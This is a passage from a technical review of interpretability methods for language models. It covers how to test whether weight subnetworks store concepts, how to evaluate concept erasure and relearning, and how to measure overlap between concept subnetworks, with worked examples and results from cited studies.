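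Models trained in the same way can also develop different mechanisms. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in random seed. They replaced the outputs of some attention heads with those from a prompt that calls for a different name, and looked for the smallest set of heads that made the model switch to that name more than 90% of the time. In one run a single head was enough, while the smallest set they found in another had five. This difference was not apparent from the two models' accuracy on the task, which was 99% and 97%.

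He and colleagues also calculated the minimum average number of trials needed to support such a claim. It is ln(1/α)/D, where α is the accepted risk of a false claim and D measures how easily one trial distinguishes the actual model from the most similar model for which the claim is false. For the claim that a given set of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time, D is the KL divergence between the true success rate and 90%. With α = 5%, the claim needs an average of at least 180 trials if the true rate is 95%, and at least 5,200 if it is 91%.

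Researchers who test many sets on the same prompts and report the best one can easily overestimate its success rate. When the best set's true success rate was just below the threshold, tests on 100 prompts wrongly put some set above it 38% of the time. The sequential test by He and colleagues keeps collecting trials until the evidence is strong enough. In seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, it confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits, and the number of trials fell within the predicted range for nine in ten. These experiments changed the outputs of attention heads rather than weights, but the same limits would apply to a weight mask with a measurable success rate.

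### Rebuilding activations or preserving predictions

Whether a subnetwork is sufficient also depends on what it is supposed to preserve. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) compared several goals for what to preserve in seven language models, at eight stages of training and six layers each. They split a layer's activations into a sum of patterns and gave each pattern a strength between 0 and 1. They used three separate sets of text, one to fit the patterns, one to learn the strengths and one to measure the results. They masked parts of activations, not weights, and called the patterns "concepts" without linking them to named meanings.

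For each goal, the table gives the median share of the patterns' total strength that the mask kept. An activation error of 1 equals the error from replacing every activation with the average activation. The change in predictions is the KL divergence from the original predictions, divided by the original loss.

| Goal of the mask | Share kept | Activation error | Change in predictions | Accuracy lost |
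|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the activations | 73.0% | 0.215 | 0.9% | 0.37 points |
| Preserve what a simple readout can extract | 83.4% | 0.270 | 1.4% | 0.47 points |
| Preserve the model's own predictions | 6.6% | 0.959 | 2.0% | 0.80 points |

The masks trained to preserve predictions keep less than a tenth as much as those trained to rebuild activations. They rebuild the activations hardly better than a constant would, but the predictions stay close to the original ones. Suppose an activation has two independent patterns. The first accounts for 99% of the variation, but later layers use only the second, which accounts for 1%. A mask that keeps only the first pattern has an activation error of 0.01 but loses the prediction, while one that keeps only the second has an error of 0.99 and preserves it. Bernas and colleagues suggest that such differences explain much of the gap between the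 two kinds of mask.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. They tried only one penalty on mask size and used it for every goal, although the losses have different scales. A stronger penalty might have shrunk the masks for rebuilding activations. They also caution that different patterns can preserve the same behaviour and that a masked activation may not resemble any natural one.

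Despite its title, the study does not identify when in training a concept becomes sufficient. The masks disturbed predictions more at later stages of training in the three Pythia models, but less in EuroBERT-210M. Bernas and colleagues did not set a threshold for sufficiency or follow individual patterns from one stage to the next.

In a search over weights, the loss used in the isolation test should therefore match the claim. A subnetwork that reproduces the model's answers about volcanoes may be far smaller than one that reproduces its activations on text about volcanoes. The smaller subnetwork's failure to reproduce those activations doesn't show that it is wrong.

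### What each pattern of results permits

The table assumes that the researcher measured everything on held-out examples. "Harm" means harm to the concept's behaviour unless the table says otherwise.

| Result | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| Removal does about as much harm as the matched random controls | The model needs weights of this kind, but there is no evidence that these particular weights matter to the concept |
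| Removal does more harm than the controls, but equal harm to unrelated concepts | The subnetwork is important to the model in general |
| Removal does harm only with the wording used in the search | The subnetwork matters for that wording, not for the concept as a whole |
| Zeroing does harm, but averages and values from other inputs do not | The model needs a constant signal from the subnetwork, with no evidence that the signal carries information about the concept |
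| Removal harms mainly this concept, but isolation fails | The concept's behaviour depends on the subnetwork, which needs help from other weights |
| Isolation works, but removal does little harm | The subnetwork can produce the behaviour, but the model has a copy, compensates or normally uses another route |
| Isolation works equally well for a mask on an untrained model | The search may have created the behaviour |
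| Removal harms mainly this concept, and isolation works much better than on an untrained model | The subnetwork is necessary and sufficient under the kinds of ablation tested |
| The same, but new seeds or methods select different weights | This is one of several subnetworks that pass, so it does not show where the model stores the concept |
| The same, and new seeds, data and methods select largely the same weights | The concept's behaviour depends on a stable set of weights in this model, though not necessarily in others |
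| Neither removal nor isolation has an effect | There is no evidence that the subnetwork matters, although a copy could still be hiding a contribution |

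## Removing or editing a concept through its weights

A successful edit is weaker evidence than a removal test that researchers have found where a model stores a concept. A removal test sets weights to zero, so their new values are fixed in advance. Training an edit means searching for values that produce the desired behaviour, and such values may exist in many parts of a model. Changing a few weights may therefore make the model forget a fact or give a new answer even if the fact was not stored in those weights.

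Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They selected the 16 heads whose activations best predicted whether an answer was true. Adding a "truthful" direction to their outputs made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the selected set, and about as well as an edit to all heads. They also tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone was enough.

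An edit therefore supports a claim about where a concept is located only if the best edit of the same size to other weights doesn't have the same effect. Hand edits, such as Braun and colleagues' change to emoticons, are less able to create a behaviour because they involve no training, but they need the same comparison.

### Three outcomes of removal

An edit can stop a model from giving an answer, remove the information behind the answer, or prevent the model from relearning it with little training. In the four-weight network, subtracting 3 from the logit lowers the probability of "Prize" from 88% to 27%, so the network no longer gives that answer, but every weight that produced it is intact.

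Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found a similar gap in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each edit, they trained only selected parts of a model to make it name the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. After some of these edits, a probe could still read the right sport from early layers with almost 100% accuracy. The model doesn't necessarily use what a probe can read, but the new answers also failed to carry over to multiple-choice questions to a meaningful extent, except with one method of selecting the parts.

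Relearning needs a separate test. For example, fine-tuning brought Bayazit and colleagues' masked GPT-2 to within about four points of the complete model on CommonsenseQA. But the speed of relearning doesn't prove whether an edit removed the information. A model that never knew a fact may also learn it from a few examples, and an edit that damages the whole model can make any training slower.

### PISCES

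Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, introduced PISCES, a method that removes a concept from the output weights of MLP neurons. An MLP layer's output is Σ *a*ᵢ**v**ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ is the activity of neuron *i* and **v**ᵢ is its list of output weights. PISCES edits **v**ᵢ in four steps:

1. **Split the weights into features.** PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of feature directions, each with its own strength. The autoencoder learned these features from MLP outputs. PISCES applies it to each **v**ᵢ instead, which is reasonable because the outputs are weighted sums of these vectors.
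2. **Select the concept's features.** Multiplying a feature's direction by the model's final matrix gives its effect on the logit of every token. PISCES keeps features whose most strongly raised or lowered tokens mostly relate to the concept, and a person checks the selection.
3. **Select the neurons.** For each feature, PISCES finds the highest strength in any neuron and selects the neurons that reach at least a fraction τ of it. Editing every neuron would add up many small reconstruction errors.
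4. **Edit and rebuild.** In the selected neurons, PISCES sets the feature's strength to −μ times the highest strength, where μ is zero or more. It then turns the features back into a vector, which replaces **v**ᵢ in the model.

Suppose a neuron has a strength of 3 for a "Harry Potter" feature and 4 for a "castle" feature, and the highest "Harry Potter" strength in any neuron is 5. With τ = 0.5, the cutoff is 2.5, so PISCES selects the neuron. With μ = 1, it changes the "Harry Potter" strength from 3 to −5 and leaves "castle" at 4. Step 2 depends on the words a feature promotes, so PISCES doesn't test whether the gradient of a per-concept loss would find the right weights.

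Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared PISCES with four other methods. MEMIT and AlphaEdit rewrite facts in the MLP matrices, ELM trains a LoRA adapter, and RMU fine-tunes the model to change its internal activations. For every concept and model, they tried 100 settings of each method and chose the best using separate validation questions.

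The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's. The last column shows accuracy on the concept questions after further training on text about the concept, with passages containing the answers removed.

| Model and method | Concept | Similar topics | General knowledge | Concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: MEMIT | 16.1% | 38.0% | 56.9% | 52.1% |
| Gemma: AlphaEdit | 24.5% | 40.1% | 57.0% | 79.5% |
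| Gemma: ELM | 15.0% | 53.9% | 89.3% | 85.4% |
| Gemma: RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 92.3% | 79.4% |
| Gemma: PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 97.2% | 51.5% |
| Llama: MEMIT | 24.5% | 58.7% | 92.8% | 100.8% |
| Llama: AlphaEdit | 73.6% | 77.2% | 80.7% | 102.3% |
| Llama: ELM | 21.2% | 71.1% | 98.2% | 103.1% |
| Llama: RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| Llama: PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 99.4% | 65.4% |

PISCES removed slightly more of the target concept than the next best method in each model, but the differences are well within the margin of error. On Gemma, it harmed similar topics much less than ELM did and resisted relearning much better. On Llama, it differed from RMU only in relearning. MEMIT resisted relearning about as well as PISCES on Gemma, but it also destroyed much of the model's general knowledge, and some of its resistance may result from that damage. PISCES's largest lead in resistance to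 relearning is 38 points, over ELM on Llama, though Gur-Arieh and colleagues report 41 points in the abstract of the version published in November 2025.

Even with PISCES, relearning restored 43% of the lost accuracy on Gemma and 63% on Llama. Because the training text contained no answers, some of the knowledge probably survived the edit, perhaps in the attention layers, which PISCES doesn't change. PISCES's resistance to relearning is also hard to interpret, because a negative strength makes a neuron suppress the concept's words. Further training may have to undo that suppression first, which would slow relearning even if the information were still there.

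The results depend on how well the autoencoder's features match the concept. PISCES worked best on concepts with clear features of their own, such as golf and baseball, and less well on uranium. The model also tended to lose more general knowledge when removing a concept required more features, with a correlation of −0.64 across the 11 concepts.

### How removed concepts return

In an early study, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) followed a concept as it moved to other neurons. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to label names in text, then deleted the half of its neurons most closely associated with place names. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After retraining for two passes through the training data, the score was back at 0.915. The proportion of strongly place-related neurons had fallen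 in the last layer and risen two layers earlier. One neuron that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" now also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

This shows that a model can rebuild a concept elsewhere, but not that it does so unusually fast, since the original fine-tuning took only three passes through the data. The choice of neurons is also questionable, because deleting the selected half in DistilGPT2 lowered F1 less (from 0.434 to 0.385) than deleting a random half did (from 0.443 to 0.219).

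Newer tests try to recover knowledge without showing the model the answers again. Guo and colleagues, for example, split the forgotten facts into two independent halves, retrained the model on one half and tested it on the other. An improvement on the second half suggests that the edit had only hidden those facts. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), which developed this approach, recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every unlearning method it evaluated. This figure applies to information from pretraining and to edits that preserved the model's other abilities.

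The result also depends on the training data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared training on text about the same topic as the forgotten material with training on text that had a similar sentence structure. Text with a similar structure brought back more of the forgotten material for all three unlearning methods tested, possibly because the methods mainly suppress a form of answer, which similar sentences then restore. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) compares training on forgotten, retained and unrelated data. It also found that further training reversed the forgetting but rounding the weights to four bits did not, so a model that passes one recovery test may still fail another.

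### Leftover traces or an easily learned concept

Fast relearning can mean that the edit left traces of the concept, or that the concept is easy for any similar model to learn. Suppose an editor deletes *b* and *c* from the four-weight network, then trains it on "Nobel Peace Prize", moving each weight by 0.1 times its gradient at every step. The probability of "Prize" passes 80% after 15 steps. A network whose weights all start at zero needs 44 steps, so the edited network seems to benefit from having kept the neuron that recognises "Nobel Peace".

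But a network that had never seen "Prize" might still have learned that neuron from phrases such as "Nobel Peace laureate", and it would also need 15 steps. Compared with that network, the edited one has no trace of the concept.

The best control is therefore a model with the same architecture and training, except for the concept's data. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) used such a control, called an oracle. One 100-million-parameter model learned from a billion tokens of text to keep and a billion to forget, while the oracle learned only from the text to keep. The experimenters then trained both the first model and a model with random starting weights to imitate the oracle's outputs.

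All three models then trained on the forgotten text for 500 steps. The imitator that had once learned this text relearned it rapidly, while the one that started from random weights learned it at about the oracle's speed. Both imitators had been trained to match the oracle's outputs, so the difference is good evidence that this training left traces of the text in the first imitator. In another experiment, the oracle trained on extra web text in place of the text to forget, so that both models trained for the same number of steps.

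A trace can be real but small. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them to another. One model lost German while learning French, until its German accuracy was about the same as with shuffled audio. It later relearned German to 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had learned English before French, so most of the saving came from its earlier training on German rather than from having learned another language before French.

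They also swapped layers between models that had once learned German and models that had not. The relearning advantage shrank most when they swapped the earliest layers, which suggests that those layers held most of the useful traces. These models forgot German through further training, so a deliberate edit might leave different traces.

### Does location tell an editor where to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether an edit works best in the layer where a fact appears to be stored. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. The more the restoration raises the probability of "France", the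 more information about the fact those activations seem to carry.

They then inserted a false answer at each of nine layers with ROME, a method that adds a rank-one change to one MLP matrix. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The layer edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

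One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. However, Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact. Across these cases, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add. In their view, causal tracing identifies where activations carry a fact, which is a separate question from where to edit it.

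Guo and colleagues reply that some ways of locating a fact are more useful than others. In their account, early and middle MLP layers look up an athlete's sport and add it to the activation, and later parts of the model turn it into an answer. Methods such as causal tracing, which measure only the effect on the output, tend to select the later parts. Editing those parts can change one form of answer without changing what the model looked up.

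They located the lookup layers by finding where a probe's accuracy for the athlete's sport rose most steeply, then trained only the MLP weights in those layers. Retraining on half the facts recovered about 20% of the forgotten information in the other half, compared with as much as 63% when causal tracing was used to choose the edits. The new answers also carried over to multiple-choice questions better, by more than 40 percentage points.

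This is good evidence that the way researchers locate a fact can matter, but the relearning result comes from a single task. Relearning was too easy to distinguish the methods when Guo and colleagues edited all the athletes in one sport, and too hard when they used CounterFact, a set of more varied facts. They also selected whole MLP layers by hand, so the result doesn't show that masks over single weights would have the same benefit.

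Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided relying on imperfect searches by planting facts in known weights. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on facts about invented authors, storing the facts to be forgotten in the output weights of a random 10% of MLP neurons. They then applied four unlearning methods to either those neurons or another random 10%. Targeting the neurons that held the facts did not significantly improve the balance between forgetting and retention.

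Unlearning adjusts weights until the output changes, and other neurons can apparently cancel the effect of the neurons where the facts were planted. Even when Lee and colleagues trained each MLP layer to match a model that had never seen the facts, updating the wrong neurons worked about as well as updating the right ones. This result supports Hase and colleagues' explanation and is hard to attribute to a poor search for the right neurons.

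Boglioni and colleagues' results with planted details seem to suggest the opposite. Knowing the details' location hardly improved the initial forgetting, but it made email addresses harder to recover. Location may therefore matter little for suppressing an answer and more for preventing its return, which Lee and colleagues did not test. The comparison is less controlled than Lee and colleagues', since the method that knew the location also used a different training loss. Repeating their experiment with a relearning test would help settle the question.

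A concept may also be harder to remove without damaging others if the model's representations of them overlap. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested three unlearning methods on the same data, varying only the model. With all three methods, models that kept concepts more separate achieved a better balance between forgetting and retention.

### What an editor should measure

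Anyone removing or editing a concept should first test it with held-out wordings and in different formats. Rephrasing a sentence that ends in the answer is a weaker test than switching to multiple choice, because the model still has to produce the same word in the same position. The test should also include questions that rely on the concept without naming it.

Tests of concept removal need separate questions about neighbouring concepts, because a general knowledge test can miss damage to them. On Gemma, ELM preserved 89% of general knowledge but only 54% of accuracy on topics similar to the removed one. The separate questions should also cover facts of the same type as the removed ones. In preliminary experiments, Boglioni and colleagues found that some methods did poorly when the details to forget and the details to keep were of the same type, such as two sets of phone numbers. Their main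 tests therefore used different types, which made selective forgetting easier.

Tests of general ability should cover writing as well as factual questions. On Gemma, MEMIT roughly halved the score for following instructions coherently. Such damage also makes the relearning test harder to interpret, because a badly damaged model may relearn slowly even if it still contains the concept.

For that test, the editor should fix the data, learning rate and number of training steps in advance, then train the edited model, the original model and a control that never learned the concept. One way to express the result is

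remaining advantage = (edited − control) / (original − control)

where each term is accuracy on held-out questions after the same training. Suppose the edited model reaches 60% and the original 90%. If the control reaches 55%, the remaining advantage is 0.14, so most of the edited model's accuracy reflects how easy the concept is to learn. If the control reaches only 20%, the advantage is 0.57, and the edit has probably left much of the concept behind. Several budgets are better than one, because a long enough run can bring all three models to the same accuracy and hide a large difference in speed.

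Training a control from scratch takes too much compute for most large models. For planted facts, a copy of the model from before the planting can serve as the control, if it then gets the same amount of other training. For concepts from pretraining, an editor can retrain the edited model on half of a set of independent facts and test it on the other half. This can reveal hidden knowledge, but it can't measure how quickly a model without that knowledge would have learned the same facts.

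## Measuring how far the subnetworks of different concepts overlap

Removing one concept's subnetwork can damage another concept, possibly because both depend on some of the same weights. The usual measure of this overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both subnetworks divided by the number in at least one. An index means little by itself because it depends on how many weights the subnetworks contain, where in the model those weights lie and how reliably the search finds them.

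### Chance levels, ceilings and angles

Suppose two masks each select a random share *d* of a model's *N* weights. They have about *d*²*N* weights in common and cover about (2*d* − *d*²)*N* between them, so the expected index is

*d* / (2 − *d*)

For two random subnetworks of equal density, the expected Jaccard index (shared weights divided by all weights in either subnetwork) is about 0.007 at a density of 1.4%, 0.010 at 2% and 0.33 at 50%. A difference in size also limits how high the index can go. If one subnetwork contains 1% of the weights and lies entirely inside another that contains 4%, the index is only 0.25, so it helps to report the fraction of the smaller subnetwork that is shared as well.

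The formula assumes that every weight is equally likely to end up in a mask. But if two masks with a density of 1.4% both lie in the same tenth of the model, their density there is 14%, and random choices within that tenth would give an index of 0.075. Calculating the chance level separately for each layer or matrix is therefore better. If the masks for two concepts contain 50,000 and 40,000 of a layer's million weights, they should share about 50,000 × 40,000 / 1,000,000 = 2,000 by chance. If they share 6,000, their density in that layer explains only a third of the overlap.

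The realistic maximum for the overlap between two concepts is the overlap between two searches for the same concept, run with different seeds and examples. If that maximum is 0.09 and chance is 0.01, a seemingly small index of 0.05 between two concepts is halfway from chance to the maximum. Bayazit and colleagues found that weight masks for the same facts overlapped hardly more than masks for different facts. With a maximum that low, the overlap gives almost no information about how the concepts are related.

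For parameter components and gradients, researchers can compare directions instead of sets. Two random directions in the space of GPT-2 small's 85 million weights typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 0.0001, so even a small value can be far above chance. Cosine similarity and set overlap can also give opposite results. In the 2 × 2 matrix used earlier to explain rank-one components, components A and B both use all four weights, so their Jaccard index is 1. But their directions are at right angles, so a researcher can still remove one without the other.

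The cosine similarity between two rank-one components of the same matrix is the cosine between their input directions times the cosine between their output directions. If the output directions are orthogonal, the product is zero even when the input directions are identical, in which case text about one concept would activate both components. It therefore makes sense to report the two cosines separately.

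### The cross-removal table

Overlap shows which weights the subnetworks share. To test whether the subnetworks work separately, a researcher can remove each one in turn and measure how much accuracy the model loses on every concept. The entries in this invented example are losses in percentage points.

| Removed subnetwork | Volcano questions | Earthquake questions | Roman history questions |
|---|---|---|---|
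| Volcanoes | 40 | 25 | 5 |
| Earthquakes | 20 | 45 | 5 |
| Roman history | 30 | 35 | 30 |

Li and Subramani's specificity gap is the damage to a concept from removing its own subnetwork minus the average damage from removing the others, so it compares the entries in one column. The gap is 40 − (20 + 30)/2 = 15 points for volcanoes and 30 − (5 + 5)/2 = 25 points for Roman history. Roman history has the largest gap, yet removing its subnetwork harms volcano questions as much as Roman history questions, and earthquake questions more. This is visible only along the row, where the same calculation gives 30 − (30 + 35)/2 = −2.5 points. The column shows whether a concept depends more on its own subnetwork than on the others, and the row shows the side effects of removing that subnetwork. Both comparisons average 18.3 points over the three concepts, so an average can hide side effects like those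 of removing the Roman history subnetwork.

### Large parts recur, neurons are specific

Li and Subramani measured overlap and cross-removal in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, for six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, choosing the right name, finding an object's colour, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each prompt, they made a slightly altered version with a different answer and scored how much each part of the model contributes to the difference. They scored the parts with two methods, EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients, and RelP, which uses a modified form of backpropagation. They kept the top 10% of parts for each prompt and defined a task's circuit as the parts kept for at least half of its prompts.

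| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical share of a prompt's parts that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, setting activity to zero | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, using average activity | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

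Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are very similar across a task's prompts, but also across different tasks. Removing another task's circuit reduces performance on a task about as much as removing its own. Circuits made of neurons are far more specific to their task, although few neurons recur across a task's prompts.

The size of the circuits probably explains part of this contrast. In the two Gemma models, the circuits contain more than 20 of the 26 MLP blocks. Removing that many would ruin almost any task, so the gap was likely to be near zero. The neuron circuits in Gemma-2-2B contain only about 1% of its neurons. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons for each prompt instead of 10%, the average gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 with RelP.

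The number of MLP blocks also changes the overlap expected by chance. Random circuits with a density of 10% would normally have an index of 0.05, but random circuits with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks as those in the Gemma models would have an index of about 0.7. The measured average in the Gemma models is about 0.8, so their overlap mostly comes from having few blocks to choose from. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same calculation gives less than 0.2 and the measured average is about 0.35, so the overlap there needs another explanation.

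The ceiling is a bigger problem, because the two methods' circuits for the same task overlap less than EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks do. Each method seems to select certain parts more often, whatever the task. EAP-IG, for example, selects more MLP blocks in the Gemma models and more parts in early layers. Comparing two concepts' subnetworks found by different methods would therefore mostly measure the difference between the methods.

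Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks, using only the heads and MLP blocks that appear in the circuit for every prompt of a task. Removing the parts shared by both tasks did the most damage for every task except addition. Removing the parts exclusive to one task usually harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. But the parts exclusive to addition accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition and only 25% of the accuracy on other tasks. Finding a part in only one task's circuit is therefore weak evidence that the part is specific to that task.

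Li and Subramani also tried the features of a sparse autoencoder in Gemma-2-2B. Feature circuits had a tenth as many units as neuron circuits but were about as specific. They were also somewhat more consistent, mainly because of the addition task. The task with names shows why consistency can be misleading. Removing the 256 features that recur across its prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features greatly reduced the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. If all of a concept's examples follow one template, a search that keeps only what they have in common could likewise find the template instead of the concept.

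### From tasks and activations to concepts and weights

Switching off a neuron has the same effect as deleting its output weights, and switching off a head has the same effect as deleting the weights that carry its output. The removal results therefore also apply to weight masks that cover whole neurons and heads. Masks over single weights may continue the trend, since Bayazit and colleagues' weight masks were more specific than their neuron masks but varied more between searches. However, those searches differed in their random seeds, not in their examples.

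The two approaches differ more in how they select parts of the model. A part that is equally active on the original and altered prompts gets a score of zero, even if the model can't answer without it. A score based on deleting weights could find such a part, so the two approaches may give different overlaps for the same pair of concepts.

Tasks are also broader than concepts. Answering a multiple-choice question about volcanoes involves reading the options and producing a letter, as well as knowing about volcanoes. The highest neuron overlap Li and Subramani found was between the easy and hard science questions, at 0.35 to 0.56 depending on the model, while no other pair exceeded 0.19. The two sets of science questions share both a subject and a format, so we can't tell from the overlap which of the two the neurons serve. Two concepts tested in the same format could also look related because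 of the format. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing each concept in several formats and comparing concepts tested in different formats.

### Separate neurons without separate functions

A low overlap can be equally misleading. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) compared neurons for English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, and separately for four school and university subjects, in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each group of four, they divided every neuron's average activity on each kind of text by its total over all four, then selected the 2% of neurons with the highest share for each language or subject.

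| | Languages and code | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Jaccard index | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| Effect of removing a set | The loss rose by 1.8 to 3.4 on the set's own text and hardly changed on the rest | A subject's own questions suffered at most 2.4 times as much as other subjects' questions |

The effects are averages for each model, after subtracting the effect of removing random neurons. Removing one language's set has little effect on other languages. For example, removing the Chinese set from Mistral-7B raised the loss by 8.58 on Chinese and by 0.01 on English. The subject sets overlap almost as little as the language sets, but removing one also considerably harms performance on other subjects.

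The selection rule explains much of the low overlap. A neuron's four shares add up to 1, so a high share for Spanish leaves less for Chinese. If the shares varied at random around 25%, following a normal distribution, the shares for any two languages would have a correlation of −1/3. This would lower the expected index at a density of 2% from 0.010 to about 0.0006, and most measured values are close to that. An overlap below the usual chance level is therefore not evidence that the model represents the languages separately.

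Biomedicine and elementary science have an overlap index of 0.012 to 0.016. This is barely above the usual chance level, but by the same calculation it is about 20 times the level that the rule would produce with random shares. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the overlap to the biology in both sets of questions.

The rule also excludes neurons needed for every subject. A neuron with an activity of 10 on every subject has a share of 25% for each, so the rule never selects it. A neuron with an activity of 0.4 on biomedicine and 0.1 on each other subject has a share of 57% for biomedicine and would rank near the top, although it may contribute very little. More than four in five of the selected neurons have a share below 39% for the subject they were selected for, so most of their activity occurs on other subjects.

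Disjoint sets can also be steps in the same computation. In the four-weight network, removing either {*a*} or {*b*, *c*} destroys the same behaviour because *a* supplies what *b* and *c* pass on. Only cross-removal can show that two such sets don't work separately. Its result also depends on which concepts the table includes. The code set looked exclusive in the table of four languages, but Armstrong and colleagues then tested the models on 150 mathematics problems in English. Removing the code set lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons did, while removing the English set changed it by between +1 and −13 points. Results from so few problems are noisy (in one model, removing random neurons raised accuracy by 5 points), but the effect of the code set was large in all three models.

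Their explanation is that separate units form only where the training data use different tokens, as Spanish and Chinese do but biology and physics mostly don't. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't vary the training data. It also measured languages by loss on running text but subjects by accuracy on questions. Neurons that produce Chinese characters could affect the loss on Chinese text without storing anything else about the language.

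### Modules for different kinds of reasoning

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) give evidence against a strict version of that explanation in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, nearly all in English or code. The tasks cover language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, which depend on different networks in the human brain. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to the difference between a problem and an altered version with a different answer.

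Pairs of tasks from the same domain had an average Jaccard index of 0.129, compared with 0.030 for pairs from different domains. Sets of neurons chosen uniformly at random would have an expected index of 0.0005, so even tasks from different domains share about 60 times as many neurons as random sets would.

To test whether the domains matter, Han and colleagues used a permutation test. They kept the table of overlaps fixed, shuffled the domain labels among the tasks 10,000 times and recalculated the difference between same-domain and cross-domain overlap each time. None of the shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one. Because the overlaps don't change, a search that favours the same layers for every task can't produce this result, though one that favours different layers for different domains could.

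The same test works for a map of concepts, but only if the map has enough concepts. Six concepts can be split into two groups of three in only 10 ways, so the probability can't fall below 10%. Eight concepts can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, which lowers the minimum to 2.9%.

A permutation test can't show why tasks in the same domain use overlapping neurons. Their prompts may be similar, and seven of the nine physical tasks share a template. Han and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of the prompts' wording and meaning in four ways. Tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. In GPT-2 small, which can't do most of the reasoning tasks, the language tasks were separate from the rest, but there was little separation among the three kinds of reasoning. These are good controls, although neither isolates the effect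 of a shared template.

Cross-removal gave similar results. Disrupting the neurons selected for one task lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. This contrast weakens as more neurons are selected for each task.

| Share of neurons selected | Index, same domain | Index, different domains | Chance level | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, other domains |
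|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.128 | 0.024 | 0.0003 | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 0.129 | 0.030 | 0.0005 | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.047 | 0.005 | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 0.141 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

The overlaps are averages over six models, and the accuracy losses are for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. At a density of 0.05%, the overlap index for tasks in the same domain is 5.4 times that for tasks in different domains, but at 5% it is only 1.4 times. Specialised neurons therefore seem to be a small group at the top of the ranking, and a study that reports only one density could make a model look modular or not, depending on the density chosen.

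The size of the accuracy losses also depends on the intervention. Han and colleagues replaced the selected neurons' activity with their activity on the altered problem, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Setting the neurons to zero in the same model had much smaller effects. For formal reasoning, for example, it reduced accuracy within the domain by 6.2 points, compared with 32.9 for replacement. That loss was still larger than the loss in other domains, so the evidence that these neurons are specialised is stronger than the evidence that they are necessary.

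The selection rule is one likely reason for the conflict with Armstrong and colleagues, since Han and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, not by relative activity. Model size is a less convincing reason, because Li and Subramani also selected by effect and found specific neuron circuits in models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks also differ, so applying both rules to the same subjects and models would be a more direct test.

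### Related languages and versions of one task

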